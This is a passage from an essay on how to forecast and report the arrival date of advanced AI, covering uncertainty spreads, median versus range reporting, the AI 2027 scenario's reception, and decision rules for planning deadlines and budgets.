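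Humbali then falls back on thirty years as the humblest possible median. Humbali thinks it would be overconfident to say that AGI probably will arrive within thirty years, as a shorter median implies, or that it probably won't, as a longer one implies. The same reasoning would support a median of ten years or three hundred.

A worked example shows what more uncertainty does by itself. Suppose the wait for advanced AI follows a log-normal distribution with a median of five years, and the forecaster doubles the spread from 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude:

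| | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 9% | 25% |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 2% | 16% |
| Peak | 3.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Median | 5 years | 5 years |
| Mean | 6.3 years | 13 years |

The extra uncertainty makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. It moves the peak earlier and the mean later but leaves the median unchanged. Humbali's mistake may be easy to make because the distribution can stretch much further late than early, so the mean does move later, as he expects.

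Doubt about the model can move the median if the forecaster has a fallback forecast for the case where the model is wrong. Suppose the forecaster with the narrower curve gives a 20 percent chance that the model is useless. If the fallback is a wide curve with a median of thirty years, the overall median rises from 5 to 5.9 years. If the fallback has a median of two years, the overall median falls to about 4.5. In either case, the forecaster has to defend the fallback.

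According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's January 2026 forecast put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model did. But he put AI that beats top experts a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out AI's effects on chip development and the wider economy. Yudkowsky also reports moving his dates a little later, after noticing that events tended to happen later than he guessed. Unlike Humbali, he offers evidence that the guesses erred in one direction.

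### Refusing to name a year

Yudkowsky had not tried to work out his own median when he wrote the dialogue. He thought naming years harmed clear thinking, and he feared any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried about the effect of such dates on people's mental health.

His view has some historical support. He points out that people predicted both powered flight and nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone got the timing right. Two years before each arrived, some people still said it was fifty years away. He therefore recommends plans that would work with two years' warning, or possibly less, which a government can make without knowing the median.

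The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky must have an implicit probability distribution over dates, and that it must have a median. He largely concedes this. People who plan for the future treat some dates as more likely than others, and if their choices fit no distribution, those choices will undermine one another.

Actions reveal only part of a person's probability distribution, though. Suppose someone turns down a project that would do three times as much good as the alternative but take ten years to pay off, solely because advanced AI might arrive first. They are acting as if the chance of arrival within ten years is more than two-thirds, which sets a lower bound for just one date.

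A forecaster can reasonably refuse to name a median, but refusing to give any probabilities is harder to defend because it prevents other people from checking the forecast or combining it with theirs. Someone who distrusts precise dates can still give a rough range, as the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did in a 1993 speech at a NASA event. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the speech itself, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls the range more sensible, and it has also lasted better, since the thirty years ended in 2023 and the range has four years left.

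### The case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives his own median, 2038, but argues that no single number is a good summary of a curve like his or Kokotajlo's. When Ord wrote the essay, in March 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five, and would miss the 10 percent chance that Kokotajlo gave to the first year and the 10 percent he gave to dates more than 25 years away.

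Ord suggests that a sensible official would instead say that advanced AI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. He admits that "no idea when it will happen" undersells the information in the curve, but thinks it misleads people less than a single year would. He also thinks that some public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. For example, his own forecast supports both the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and the claim that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

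His main argument for a broad distribution is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally capable opponents see the matter more clearly, though they presumably do about half the time. He adds that experts in other fields have evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge.

This argument is weaker for someone who has studied the evidence closely and found specific mistakes in the opposing case. Wide forecasts can also go out of date. Ord's 80 percent interval began three years away, so he gave advanced AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In November Lifland and colleagues gave AI that beats top experts a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving in the same period. Their milestone is probably easier to reach than his, which accounts for some of the difference. But if advanced AI arrives in 2027,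 Ord's forecast will score poorly despite its breadth.

Ord's loose definition of the event is another weakness, because it covers changes that could arrive years apart. For instance, AI might double the rate of technological progress long before it could take over the world. A forecast for "transformative AI" may therefore be wide partly because it is unclear which event it describes. A more precise milestone reduces that problem, but the forecaster then has to estimate how long the important changes will take to follow.

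### When several medians are equally defensible

A more radical objection applies to the distribution itself. A forecaster who chooses 10^35 FLOP as the median requirement often can't say why it shouldn't be 10^34 or 10^36. There may be reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. On this view, a forecaster who chooses one number claims knowledge they don't have, and it would be more honest to report every value the evidence doesn't rule out. The forecaster might still have good reasons to reject a median of 2060, but none for preferring 2032 to 2035.

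Reporting a range of distributions is useful, despite the usual objection that a single distribution already expresses uncertainty. The weights in a mixture are judgments too, and a single curve doesn't show how much depends on them. In the example with two views, someone who can't choose between weights of 45 and 55 percent also can't choose between medians of 2033 and 2043. But they can say that the chance of arrival by 2037 is between 46 and 55 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes.

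Ranges also have drawbacks. The logarithmic score needs one density, so a set of forecasts has no single score, and a forecaster could escape all criticism by making the set wide enough. The forecaster also has to use judgment to choose the ends of the range. And anyone funding preparations has to settle on one amount to spend. A good compromise is to publish one distribution as a best guess and show how its main probabilities change under other inputs that the forecaster can't reject.

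The November range of 35 to 65 percent has some of this benefit. Because it spans 50 percent, readers can tell that the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether the median came before or after the start of 2028, which a single median date would not have shown.

### How 2027 became a prediction

AI 2027 shows how easily a published date can stop matching a median forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and his colleagues began the first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published the scenario in April 2025. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), his co-author Scott Alexander explained that they had kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, one in which AI develops faster than in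 about 80 percent of the futures they considered.

Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction anyway, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website to correct them.

More confusion followed within weeks, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the year previously given as most likely with the output of a new model, which the model's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

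The website had also calculated the date they used by setting every input to its median value, not by taking the median date from many simulations. The two methods can give different results. In the earlier example with three possible growth rates, the first gives 6.0 years and the second gives 5.6. The gap can be much larger in a complicated model.

Naming a year attracts attention that a probability curve might not. Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on the date partly because of the title. But he also thought that many readers had correctly learned that advanced AI could arrive soon, which was much of what the authors wanted to tell them.

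Ord warned in March 2026 that people would dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passed without incident. By November the forecasters were themselves encouraging people to read the forecast as a prediction for 2027. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They qualified this in the text by giving the 35 to 65 percent range. Tadepalli reported that range accurately but then summarized the forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027.

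Tadepalli's criticism also shows why each milestone needs its own probability. METR's evidence concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect advanced AI much later often accept that AI could automate that research, but doubt that the resulting AI could soon do everything else, for example because it might lack data from other fields. If they can give only a single date for "superintelligence", readers can't tell which step they dispute.

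The press was more cautious than the forecasters this time. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article about the November revisions, ran under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is accurate, but would be equally accurate if the chance were 2 percent or 60 percent.

### What decisions need

The median date in the two-view example is 2035, but advanced AI is unlikely to arrive around then. A government that finishes its preparations that year will be about four years late if the early view is right and about sixteen years early if the late view is right.

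Even someone who has to choose a single deadline should rarely choose the median, because being late usually costs more than being early. Suppose each year of being unprepared costs c times as much as each year of being ready too soon. Setting the deadline a year later then adds a cost of c if the system has already arrived and saves a cost of 1 if it hasn't. The best deadline is the date at which

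F(t) = 1 / (1 + c)

If being late is four times as bad as being early, the deadline should be the date with a 20 percent chance of arrival before it. In the example, that is the middle of 2030, more than four years before the median. The median is the right deadline only if being late and being early are equally bad (c = 1).

Most organizations can prepare for several dates at once. Suppose a foundation can pay for urgent work that helps only if advanced AI arrives before 2034, and for slow work that helps only if it arrives after 2045. If each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same benefit, the best split is in proportion to the probabilities:

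share for urgent work = 49 / (49 + 42) = 54 percent

When the weight on the early view falls from 55 to 45 percent, this share falls from 59 to 49 percent, so the foundation has to move only a tenth of its budget even though the median shifts by ten years.

There are good arguments for giving urgent work a larger share than the probability of an early arrival. Fewer people are doing this work now than will be later, the world is less prepared for an early arrival, and it is easier to plan for conditions that resemble today's. Some of the work would still be useful if advanced AI arrived late. If each early scenario offers three times as much benefit for the same spending, the share for urgent work rises to 78 percent. Ord accepts that planners should hedge in this direction, and thinks governments hedge too little. But he suspects that some people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond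 hedging and are betting on an early date.

Long projects depend on a different part of the curve. If a project is useful only when it finishes before advanced AI arrives, the share of its value that remains is the chance that AI takes longer:

value kept = 1 − F(time the project takes)

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and is now glad he wrote it. For someone who gives a 50 percent chance to arrival before 2028, a new book would keep less than half its value. It would be worth writing only if, were AI not to arrive first, it would do more than twice as much good as a quicker project.

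Two people with the same median can reach different conclusions about such projects. With the five-year median above, a ten-year project keeps 16 percent of its value under the narrower curve and 31 percent under the wider one. Arrival within two years is also nearly three times as likely under the wider curve. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to put more resources into both emergency plans and long projects.

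Uncertainty about the date doesn't justify choosing the most convenient one. Ord compares this to the position of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. Some experts think it won't erupt, but the mayor can't act as if they were right. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because by then only the crudest responses may be left.

### A format for reporting

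A forecast should first state the event, the date of the forecast and whether it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down. It should then give the chance of arrival by each of three or four dates, which readers can use without knowing any statistics. The table shows these chances for the two-view example. Each date means the start of that year, and the causes given for the peaks are invented.

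| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI that can do 99 percent of current fully remote jobs, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Chance of arrival | 13% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 52% by 2040, 72% by 2050 |
| 80 percent interval | Late 2029 to early 2056 |
| Peaks and their causes | 2031, if present methods are enough; 2051, if several new ideas are missing |
| Most important input | Weight on the early view, here 50% |
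| Effect of changing it | At 45%, the chance by 2037 falls from 50% to 46% |
| Median | 2035, but anywhere from 2033 to 2043 if the weight moves by five points |

The probabilities of arrival by 2035 and by 2040 are almost the same, so readers can infer the gap between the peaks without a graph. They couldn't infer it from the interval or the median.

Forecasters should name the inputs that matter most so that readers can substitute their own. In August, Lifland and colleagues identified two for their method based on task length. One is the task length an Automated Coder has to reach, if any finite length is enough, and the other is whether the trend in task length will accelerate. Forecasters who change a forecast should also say which inputs changed, as the AI Futures Project did in April when it gave new estimates of how quickly task lengths were doubling.

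It also helps to include a few predictions that people can check within a year or two. Yudkowsky argues that a model good enough to predict the year AGI arrives should also be able to predict some things that happen before then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and found that his numbers were too low. He also found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. A median date for advanced AI would not have allowed these comparisons so soon.

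When there is room for only one sentence, a forecaster could summarize the forecast in the table by writing that advanced AI has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and that if it hasn't arrived by then, it will probably arrive after 2045.
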